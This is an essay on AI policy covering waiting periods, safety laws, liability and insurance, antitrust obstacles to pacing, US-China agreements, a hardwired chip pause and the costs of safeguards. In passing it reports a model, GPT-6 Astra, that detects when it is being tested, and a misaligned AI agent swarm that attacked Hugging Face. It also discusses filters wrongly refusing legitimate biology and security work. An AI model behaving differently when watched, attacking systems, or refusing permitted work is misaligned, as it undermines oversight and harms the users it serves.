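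The wait would probably already have some effect. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found Anthropic's capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow it down, so outsiders cannot check that part.

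The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated the delay with a model of AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a 60 to 90 day wait would postpone AI that matches the best human AI researchers, and so fully automates AI research, by about 2 months. It would postpone AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. One likely reason for the longer delay is that AI does more of the research between the two milestones, so each late model makes the next one later. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait would postpone the milestones by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively, if the company maintained it throughout. Its six-week delay to training one model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

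These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. Those for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei would apply the wait only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many improvements that are each too small to trigger it. Congress is also very unlikely to have a law in force by January. The real delay could easily be shorter than two months, unless the agency used its power to lengthen the wait.

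Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer period. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is more than the United States could manage without an international agreement. He would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than make permission depend on safety, because counting chips is easier than judging safety. He still supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, because he trusts it more than he trusts companies to weigh their own risks against the public's interest.

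### The duties that already exist

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties require those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on similarly large developers from 1 January 2027. None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval or observe a waiting period before training or releasing a model.

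The American thresholds miss some developers that could be serious competitors. They exempt a well-funded start-up with little revenue from most of the duties. They also leave out a developer that gets strong results from less computing power, which becomes easier as algorithms improve.

### Small firms, foreign firms and old rules

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If lawyers, auditors and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. Reason's *A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move* (2025) argues that Google or Microsoft could absorb such costs while smaller laboratories and university teams could not. It objects mainly to fifty conflicting sets of state rules, so a single national law would resolve much of its objection. Amodei's version would not, because he wants states to be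 free to add their own rules.

Exempting small developers is the usual remedy, and Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies. Hot Air replies that sample legislation from Anthropic sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, about 1% of what it says today's frontier models use. If that is accurate, the threshold would cover companies well behind the frontier. But raising it would exempt more developers, and any that later became serious competitors could skip the safeguards.

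Hot Air also suggests that Anthropic is writing rules to suit itself. It argues that the few outsiders with the expertise to evaluate frontier models mostly come from the same AI safety movement as the company. The article relies on insinuation, but a shortage of independent experts would be a weakness, as delegating certification to Boeing's employees was. Amodei would allow evaluators to come directly from the government, which would help if the government could recruit enough of them. A company can also gain from a rule without having distorted it. If Anthropic already does most of what a law requires, the law costs its rivals more than it costs Anthropic. This is partly intended, since the law is meant to stop careful developers from losing ground. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want policies that neither systematically disadvantage cautious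 developers nor concentrate power in a few companies, but these aims conflict when the cautious developers are also the largest.

Foreign competition is a harder problem. Hot Air claims that Amodei's law would bind only American companies, and that a model released in November by the Chinese company Moonshot AI is 0.6 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index. One index is weak evidence, but according to Diario TI, Amodei himself says the American lead is sometimes only 6 to 12 months. On Lifland's estimates, a waiting period might use up 2 months of that lead by the first milestone and as much as 5 by the second.

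A government can impose some duties on foreign companies. A Swiss drug company must satisfy American regulators before it sells in America, and the EU's AI Act likewise covers foreign developers that put models on the European market. This approach works for testing before sale, but less well for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It hardly works for rules about training and internal use, such as the waiting period, because an American regulator cannot inspect a laboratory in Beijing. Amodei would accompany the law with tighter controls on chip exports and on China's remote use of data centres, which might slow Chinese developers but would not make them more careful. These limits do not justify leaving competition among American companies unregulated. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be sensible, although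 the group prefers an international plan.

Rules also become outdated. The EU's threshold is about three years old, and Hot Air calls it stale. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares lawmaking to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He proposes that Congress set the duties and an agency adjust the numbers. That is faster than passing a new law, but it gives officials wide discretion in a field where experts disagree about how to measure risk.

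Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes that leading developers disclose how they manage risk, that ordinary courts handle harm as it occurs, and that states refrain from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years while everyone learns more. Waiting makes sense if the harms are small enough to correct afterwards. It is much riskier if METR is right about the acceleration, because three years could then include several generations of models, each helping to build the next.

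### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule can also make AI less safe if it applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study a supply chain with two kinds of company. A generalist builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a field such as medicine or law and sells the result. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety. The generalist then invests in performance and safety, the specialist adds to that investment, and the two share the revenue.

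In the simplest example, each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 1, which the two companies split equally. A company that adds *x* units of safety pays *x*². Performance works the same way and does not affect the choice of safety. With no rule, an extra unit of safety earns each company 0.5 and costs the company that adds it 2*x* at the margin, so each adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company's profit from safety is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

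Now suppose the law requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4, below the product's current 0.5. The generalist can then contribute no safety, because the specialist must provide the whole 0.4 itself or leave the market. The generalist's profit rises to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and final safety falls to 0.4. The specialist's profit from safety drops to 0.04, but it stays in business because it still earns money from performance.

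The generalist gains from this whenever half the legal minimum exceeds 0.1875, meaning the minimum is above 0.375. Final safety then equals the legal minimum. A minimum below 0.375 therefore changes nothing, one between 0.375 and 0.5 leaves the product less safe than it would be with no rule, and one above 0.5 makes it safer. Above 0.75, the specialist would lose money overall on these terms, so the generalist has to invest more to keep it in the market.

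| Rule | Generalist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Generalist must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A rule on the generalist alone does not backfire, because the specialist still finds it worthwhile to add its own 0.25. Suitable rules on both companies work best, doubling final safety and leaving both with higher earnings than they would have with no rule. Without the law, they could promise each other to invest this much, but the specialist moves last and would gain by adding less than it had promised. The generalist can predict this, so it cannot rely on the promise. The law makes the promise credible, much as a law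 binding two rival developers does.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the specialist backfires in every version of the model with costs of this general form, provided that both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. Letting the companies renegotiate their shares of the revenue does not prevent this. But if customers would not pay for safety, the unregulated level of safety would be zero and no rule could lower it. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and always punishes violations, and that the specialist's changes never undo the generalist's safeguards. It has only one generalist, so it does not describe a race between frontier developers. It still supports placing duties on the developers of general models as well as on the companies that adapt them, and setting the minimum above what the market already provides.

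### When compulsory insurance would help

Liability makes a developer careful only up to the amount it can lose. In the example of two developers, if a court made them split 1,000 of harm to outsiders, each would lose 500, enough to make care the better choice whatever the rival did. But if each had assets of only 100, each would lose only 100, and carelessness would still be the better choice.

Compulsory insurance for the full 500 can solve this. An insurer that can see how careful the developers are will charge each at least its expected payout, which is 25 (5% of 500) if both are careful and 100 (20% of 500) if one is careless. A developer that turns careless against a careful rival raises its expected winnings by 16.5 but pays 75 more for insurance. If both are careless, each premium is 125, more than the 37.5 that either expects to win. Neither could afford to operate, so the requirement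 would work like a licence.

Suppose the insurer cannot tell careful developers from careless ones and charges both the same. A developer again gains 16.5 by being careless, and it no longer risks even its own 100, because the insurer pays. Insurance then makes carelessness more attractive than liability alone did. Requiring too little cover also fails, because a policy for 100, however well priced, leaves the developer with the same incentives it had when 100 was all it could lose.

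Airline insurers can draw on decades of accident records. AI insurers could build up similar records of common and limited harms, such as fraud or stolen data, and could require particular precautions before offering cover. Nobody has comparable records for an AI catastrophe. If insurers refused to cover one, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. If the government covered the largest losses instead, as the United States in effect does for nuclear power by capping the industry's liability, premiums would no longer reflect the worst risks.

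Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* raises the more basic objection that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume money can make up for harm afterwards, which it cannot do after an existential catastrophe. The article therefore calls for licensing, independent testing before deployment and legal authority to halt dangerous work, alongside liability and financial backstops. Amodei likewise wants regulation in addition to liability. Insurance can discourage carelessness about harms that insurers can price and pay for, but the law has to require care directly for harms they can't.

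## The case for an agreement among rivals

A developer that holds back alone may lose its place to a rival, and a national law applies to few rivals abroad. An agreement to slow down together could avoid both problems. In the example of two developers, disaster is much less likely if both are careful than if both are careless. Each developer's chance of winning is the same in both cases, because when both are careless, neither gains an advantage over the other.

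Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If the leader alone stops for six months, it loses its whole lead. If both work at half speed, the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level. The gap in capability stays the same, and both developers have twice as long to make each new model safe. A leader therefore has good reason to want a joint slowdown. The follower also gains safety, but it has to accept staying behind, which is a serious obstacle to an agreement between the United States and China.

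### What the companies have asked for

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) now has 1,386 signatures, up from the 1,224 mentioned earlier. The signatories want an international effort, with US support, to work on tools for pacing. Most of them do not run their companies, but Amodei does, and so does Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed.

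John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, says he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. Such knowledge is valuable in itself in a stag hunt, because a developer willing to slow down alongside its rivals needs to know that they are willing too, and that they know it is willing. Schulman would also like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Sutskever is more cautious, and warns that pacing works only if it is international and could make things worse if done badly.

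In September, Amodei (2026) turned the idea into three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would admit the embedded evaluators that he later proposed to require by law. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in this order. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own.

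Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable, could take over much of the internet.

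The embedded evaluators matter more to an agreement than they would to a single company's safety. A company that promises to match its rivals' safeguards will find this hard to do if outsiders can't see those safeguards. If the same evaluators worked inside every company, each company could learn from them whether the others were keeping their word, without seeing the others' trade secrets.

For the second step, the law firm Holland & Knight describes a possible system of checkpoints. A model that could break into software at a certain success rate, for example, would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer went further. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kind of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's call on the day he published it, but their general endorsements do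 not commit their companies to any of these limits.

### Why pacing may break antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic example is competitors agreeing to produce less. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement the same way, because the companies would be agreeing to limit how fast their products improve.

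The result may depend on which of two tests the court applies. Courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal per se, condemning it without considering its benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, they apply the "rule of reason" and weigh its benefits to competition against its harms. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that falls under the per se rule.

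Even the rule of reason may not help much, because courts applying it look for benefits to competition. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering. The Court rejected the defence without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that Congress had chosen competition and that arguments for an exception should be made to Congress. AI companies that blamed competition for unsafe models would be making a very similar argument.

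The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government within 90 days of signing their agreement face ordinary damages in private lawsuits instead of triple damages. But with narrow exceptions, the Act does not protect an agreement to restrict the members' other research, and restricting that research is the main purpose of a pacing agreement.

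Holland & Knight points out that a court would look much more favourably on companies that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. But such an agreement would do less to end a race, because a company that sets its own timetable gives its rivals no assurance that it will slow down.

Amodei suggests government mediation or waivers of antitrust rules, and Holland & Knight raises the possibility of new statutory exemptions. An exemption in law would be more secure than a promise by federal officials not to sue, because private plaintiffs could still sue despite the promise. Congress could also require pacing directly, and companies would then need no agreement with their competitors.

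The companies have made one joint commitment, but it does little to end the race. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As NDTV Profit reported that month, the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Better auditing could help companies trust one another later, but a company can have excellent auditors and still develop AI as fast as it can.

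### The United States and China

States can restrict AI development without worrying about antitrust law, but no court can make them keep an agreement, so keeping it has to be in each state's interest. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

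Whether they are right depends on how bad a disaster would be for the two countries and how much winning is worth. In the two-developer example, each side preferred to match a careful rival once its loss from a disaster slightly exceeded the value of the prize. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its first game, the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is the dominant choice. New weapons and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that threaten both countries, such as misaligned AI. Both arguments therefore give little reason for restraint to someone who thinks those risks are negligible.

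A commentary in Lawfare adds that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because if both powers get transformative AI at about the same time, neither can use it to dominate the other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten it with throttling to get an agreement. The United States could instead offer China something, such as a share in the benefits of the most advanced models. Either approach might work, but a simple promise that each side will keep its current position probably won't.

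In September the US and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 2 November they had held a first round and formally upgraded the talks into a bilateral mechanism, according to Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese commentary. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before a summit later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for warning of serious incidents.

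Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither leader is reported to have agreed to slow anything down, and Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

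The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* had predicted roughly this after the leaders' September meeting. It argued that both governments want to avoid mistaking an AI accident for an attack, so they can agree to notify each other of incidents even if they disagree about superintelligence. An incident channel would also let each side practise disclosing its failures to the other, which a pacing agreement would require much more often.

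China's response to pacing is harder to judge. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said in September that China had "already rejected" it, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He opposes pacing, so his account needs support from Chinese sources. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing conference the same week that there was "a growing need, for cooperation" on AI. But he did not offer to slow down, and neither did Xi in remarks after the Shenzhen summit. China has also accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build an AI monopoly. A pacing proposal paired with tighter chip controls, like Amodei's, could easily look like part of that effort.

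The United States may be able to wait for an agreement without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies so closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work, and benefit from leaks. If American companies released their models six months later, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to learn from them.

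Limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead, though by less than one might expect. If each step in capability needs three times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its computing power falls behind by less than two-thirds of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would not necessarily need a deal with China to regulate its own companies. If so, the lack of a treaty is a poor reason not to regulate. But a lead over China would not make Chinese AI safe, so there is still a case for an eventual agreement.

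### When an agreement holds

An agreement holds if each side expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and brakes that the parties could enforce. A state thinking of cheating would mainly consider how much of an advantage it could build before the other side noticed, how the other side would respond, and how much the agreement was still worth.

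Suppose two states have agreed to pause development for 24 months. Each month of restraint is worth 1 to each state because it lowers the risk of disaster. One state secretly resumes development and gains a month of advantage, worth 3, for every month it cheats, up to six months. When the other state finds out, it resumes development too, and both lose the agreement's remaining value.

| Time left when cheating begins | Breach detected after | Gain from the advantage | Loss from ending the agreement | Net result for the cheat |
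| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | 2 months | 6 | 22 | −16 |
| 24 months | 8 months | 18 | 16 | +2 |
| 6 months | 2 months | 6 | 4 | +2 |

If the other state finds out after two months, the cheating state has gained a two-month advantage but lost 22 months of mutual restraint, so it is worse off. If detection takes eight months, the cheating state has reached its full six-month advantage and held it for two months, so cheating benefits it slightly. If a six-month advantage were enough to win the race outright, the gain would be much larger than 18, and discovering the breach in month eight would be of little use.

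Inspectors don't have to catch every breach early. If a breach in the 24-month example is always discovered after either two months or eight, an 11% chance of discovery at two months is enough to leave a cheater worse off on average. That chance would have to be much higher if a full six-month advantage were decisive.

In the last row of the table, with only six months of the race left, the cheat gains 6 and loses 4, so even prompt detection fails to deter it. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* finds the same pattern in a formal model in which states repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As artificial general intelligence (AGI) appears to get closer, less time remains in which to punish a breach. The paper recommends tying each state's position after AGI arrives to how it behaved before, and preparing this while ordinary punishment still works. For example,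 the states might agree to share the benefits of advanced AI and exclude any state that had cheated. If the cheat in the last row lost a further 5 through exclusion, it would lose more than it gained.

The injured state must also be willing to carry out the response. A state that thinks racing is extremely dangerous may prefer to keep holding back even after it discovers a breach, and a rival that knows this has little to fear. Restrictions on trade or chips are a more believable threat for such a state because they hurt the cheat without starting another dangerous project. They must still hurt the cheat more than they hurt the state imposing them.

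How quickly each country needs to detect cheating also depends on who is ahead. If China is six or seven months behind, a secret Chinese project that gained six months would almost catch up, while a similar American project would nearly double the American lead. The United States can therefore tolerate slower detection than China can, although most American objections to a deal concern Chinese cheating.

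A state has to know what its companies are doing before it can prove to others that they are complying, so RAND treats registers of computing power, licences, audits of facilities and incident reports as part of national security. Whether an agreement is possible depends on the state that has more to lose from openness, so the RAND researchers suggest that its rival could help it build these systems. They also find that shared fear of catastrophe deters some cheating without inspection, but does not deter a state that mainly wants to win the race.

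### The hardwired pause

An agreement needs a limit that outsiders can check, but capability is difficult to measure directly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues on ChinaTalk's podcast that nobody can measure the frontier. Safety is also hard to test. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, so its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also by Martin and Kelly, argues that governments can constrain development in ways that independent auditors can verify. Computer chips are a natural place to start because they are physical objects that inspectors can count.

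In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Today's most powerful AI chips can handle both training, which creates a model by adjusting its parameters, and inference, which runs the finished model to answer questions or do work. Under the proposal, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. People and companies could keep using and selling existing AI but would gradually lose the hardware needed to train its successors.

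The statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that the new chips would restrict operations that training requires but inference does not. Designers could go further and make chips that run only approved models. Three of the proposal's co-authors, writing in Mint, mention chips with one model's parameters built permanently into the circuits. Companies have little reason to buy these now, because a new model soon makes them obsolete, but a long pause would remove that problem.

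The plan takes advantage of how concentrated the chip industry is. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on one German company, Zeiss, for their mirrors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that most AI chips come from a type of production line that probably only two or three plants operate, and that two or three companies dominate the memory they need. Inspectors could monitor so few factories fairly easily. China's growing domestic industry makes this harder, although Fithian says it still depends on foreign components.

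Chips already in use are a bigger problem. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. The pause would need a census of existing chips and checks that nobody was training frontier models on them. Fithian expects purchase records and tax claims to reveal most of the chips, since a business that buys $10 million of computers normally wants the deduction. This is persuasive for American companies, but a government hiding chips from foreign inspectors could keep them out of the records.

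Scale helps the inspectors more. Fithian estimates that training Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and he says China as a whole has less computing hardware than OpenAI. To go well beyond Astra, an evader would have to run even more chips for months or years while pretending to use them for something else. Inspectors who noticed a run like Astra's within two months could stop it before it finished, but eight months would be too late.

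This advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient. If developers need half as much computing power each year to reach a given capability, matching Astra would take about 3,000 chips after five years and about 100 after ten. If the requirement halves only every two years, matching Astra would still take about 3,000 chips after ten years. Progress might be slower during a pause, because researchers could run fewer large experiments. Surpassing Astra would also take more chips than matching it. The authors acknowledge that the possible length of a pause depends on how fast efficiency improves, and that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer.

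*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. It says owners could probably repurpose some existing inference chips for training without much effort, so designers would have to make future chips deliberately bad at training. Fithian says the tools for checking how people use existing chips are also still being developed.

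Inference-only chips would also do nothing to prevent improvements that need no training. A company might get better results by giving an existing model more time on each problem, or by organising many copies of it more effectively. This could make models considerably more useful and more dangerous. A census of chips would not reveal such improvements, although chips that ran only approved software might limit them.

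### Cheating, treaties, incumbents and delay

Sacks says of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His view has some historical support, since the Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, stress how much AI could amplify a state's power, which would make cheating even more tempting.

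However, the treaty on biological weapons had no inspection system, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than 100,000 chips. The two superpowers also limited their missile defences in the same year, although they trusted each other very little. The Soviet case is a good reason to reject an AI agreement without inspections, but a weaker objection to one that limits large-scale training and has inspectors who can find the hardware. Sacks's argument is strongest about the present, because many of the necessary tools do not yet exist.

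Some people who want an AI slowdown doubt that a treaty will bring it about. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and reported that they did not expect a treaty between the United States and China. Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that a treaty is "a non-starter" because it needs Senate ratification, which requires a two-thirds vote.

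The brothers instead expect a deadly AI accident to frighten Trump and Xi into negotiating directly. A deal between leaders could bypass the Senate, but a later president could abandon it more easily than a treaty. It would also need verification tools that take years to develop, so governments would have to start work before the accident. Fist and colleagues recommend research on such tools partly because it would be cheap or useful even if the feared risks never materialised. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours talks but opposes binding commitments, and cites the Cold War hotline as a model. A hotline can stop an accident from becoming a war, but it gives neither side a reason to build AI more slowly.

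Even a verifiable agreement could entrench the companies that are already ahead. During a pause on training, for example, nobody could overtake them with a better model. The hardwired pause proposal warns that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stop them from exploiting their market power. Regulators could cap prices or make the companies license their models to competitors. A slower pace with room for newcomers would be less restrictive than a complete halt, but each newcomer would be another company to inspect and might make the race more dangerous. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which firms put less of their resources into safety as their number grows.

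The remaining objection is that people will die while they wait for the benefits of AI. Amodei takes this seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, 6 million more people would die for each year of delay.

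With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save as many lives on average as it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the reduction would need to be just under 0.4 points. Anyone who puts the risk of extinction at several per cent and thinks a year of safety research would remove a tenth of it should therefore accept the delay, unlike someone who thinks the risk is tiny or the year would be wasted.

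The drawbacks of pacing also depend on which work slows down. Fist and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly. If it becomes necessary, they would favour moving resources from the riskiest research to making automated research safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster.

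## How much safeguards cost, and whether they pay for themselves

Whether a careful developer falls behind depends on how much its safeguards cost. A developer can put a price on filters, testing and paperwork more easily than on lost capability and delay.

### Filters, refusals and lost capability

The cost of running filters has fallen sharply. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI models that read what users ask and what Claude answers, to block help with making chemical and biological weapons. In early 2025 its researchers reported that these classifiers raised the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026 they reported that a new version added only about 1% to the computing power and refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. Most of the saving comes from a first check that needs little computing power. It partly reuses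 calculations the main model has already made, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more.

If a developer spends $1 billion a year answering requests, the old filter would cost it $237 million and the new one about $10 million. These figures are based on Anthropic's own measurements, which cover a narrow set of dangers. Filters against hacking are likely to block more legitimate work, because a security engineer testing a company's defences asks many of the same questions as a criminal.

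A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, but the refusals fall mostly on people such as biologists and security researchers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and slow or stop a user's task. Anthropic said in the same week that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. These are large improvements, but a biologist can't tell from a percentage reduction alone how often the model will still refuse.

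Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which can make them worse at other tasks. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Tiansheng Huang and colleagues trained open reasoning models this way. These models work through a problem in steps before answering. They became safer but less accurate on mathematics and science questions, and training on short, blunt refusals lowered accuracy the most. Zijun Wang and colleagues found a much smaller loss in *STAR-1* (2025), where training on 1,000 carefully chosen examples raised safety scores by 40% on average and lowered reasoning scores by 1.1%. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the training method. However, both teams retrained finished models on a small scale, so their results are weak evidence of how much capability a frontier company loses when it builds safety into the whole of training.

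### Staff, testing and paperwork

Anthropic has said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July 2026. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that figure and adds that a draft of the prospectus did not disclose how much the company spends on safety research. The 6% excludes salaries and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

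In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of three proposed safety laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill. Their provisions include duties to publish and report, protection for whistleblowers, and tests of whether a model could help cause mass casualties.

He started with the cost of the tests. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already do similar work on budgets he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million. He expected GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He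 added "maybe another 1%" for outside audits and checks on chip locations, which he expects safety advocates to request next.

The percentage depends heavily on how much the developer spends on training. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025. Alexander's tenfold figure, $250 million, would have been 3.4% of that.

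Rohit Krishnan objects, in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, that a company can't separate safety work from everything else it does. Each new requirement adds people who must agree before anything happens, so the whole company tries out ideas more slowly. For example, he estimates that Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than that. He also suspects that the young researchers AI companies most want to hire would dislike extra compliance work, and that rules tend to accumulate once an apparatus exists to enforce them.

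In the comments on Strange Loop Canon, Alexander replied that he had multiplied the direct cost by ten to allow for this friction, so raising the estimate again would count the friction twice. Krishnan said he was happy to accept 1 to 2% as the extra cost, but he saw friction as "a structural limit on velocity" rather than as a tax, as Alexander did.

Neither Alexander nor Krishnan has measured how much safety work slows a company. Alexander's multiplier is an informal guess by people he does not name, and Krishnan's figure for Facebook is a headcount, which doesn't show how much the lawyers slow the business. But Krishnan has identified that a percentage of cost can hide whether safety work makes other people wait. Testers can spend a month on a finished model while engineers train the next one, and the company pays only for the testers and their chips. But if everybody has to wait a week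 for one official's signature, the company loses a week, however little it pays the official.

A commenter on Krishnan's post disputes his point about recruits, saying that compliance with the EU's AI Act consists mostly of research-like testing that staff are generally happy to do. Another commenter points out that leading developers already do almost everything on Alexander's list voluntarily, so a new law would add little for them beyond paperwork and legal risk. Alexander's first 1% covers both testing and paperwork, so the extra cost to these developers should be less than 1%, unless the paperwork slows other work in the way Krishnan fears. A developer that had done none of these things would have to pay for all of them.

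Both writers accept that some AI rules could be expensive. Alexander's example is Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, which would require schools, hospitals and small businesses to carry out yearly assessments of the AI they use. These thousands of organisations are much less able to bear the burden than a frontier developer, and some may decide not to use AI at all.

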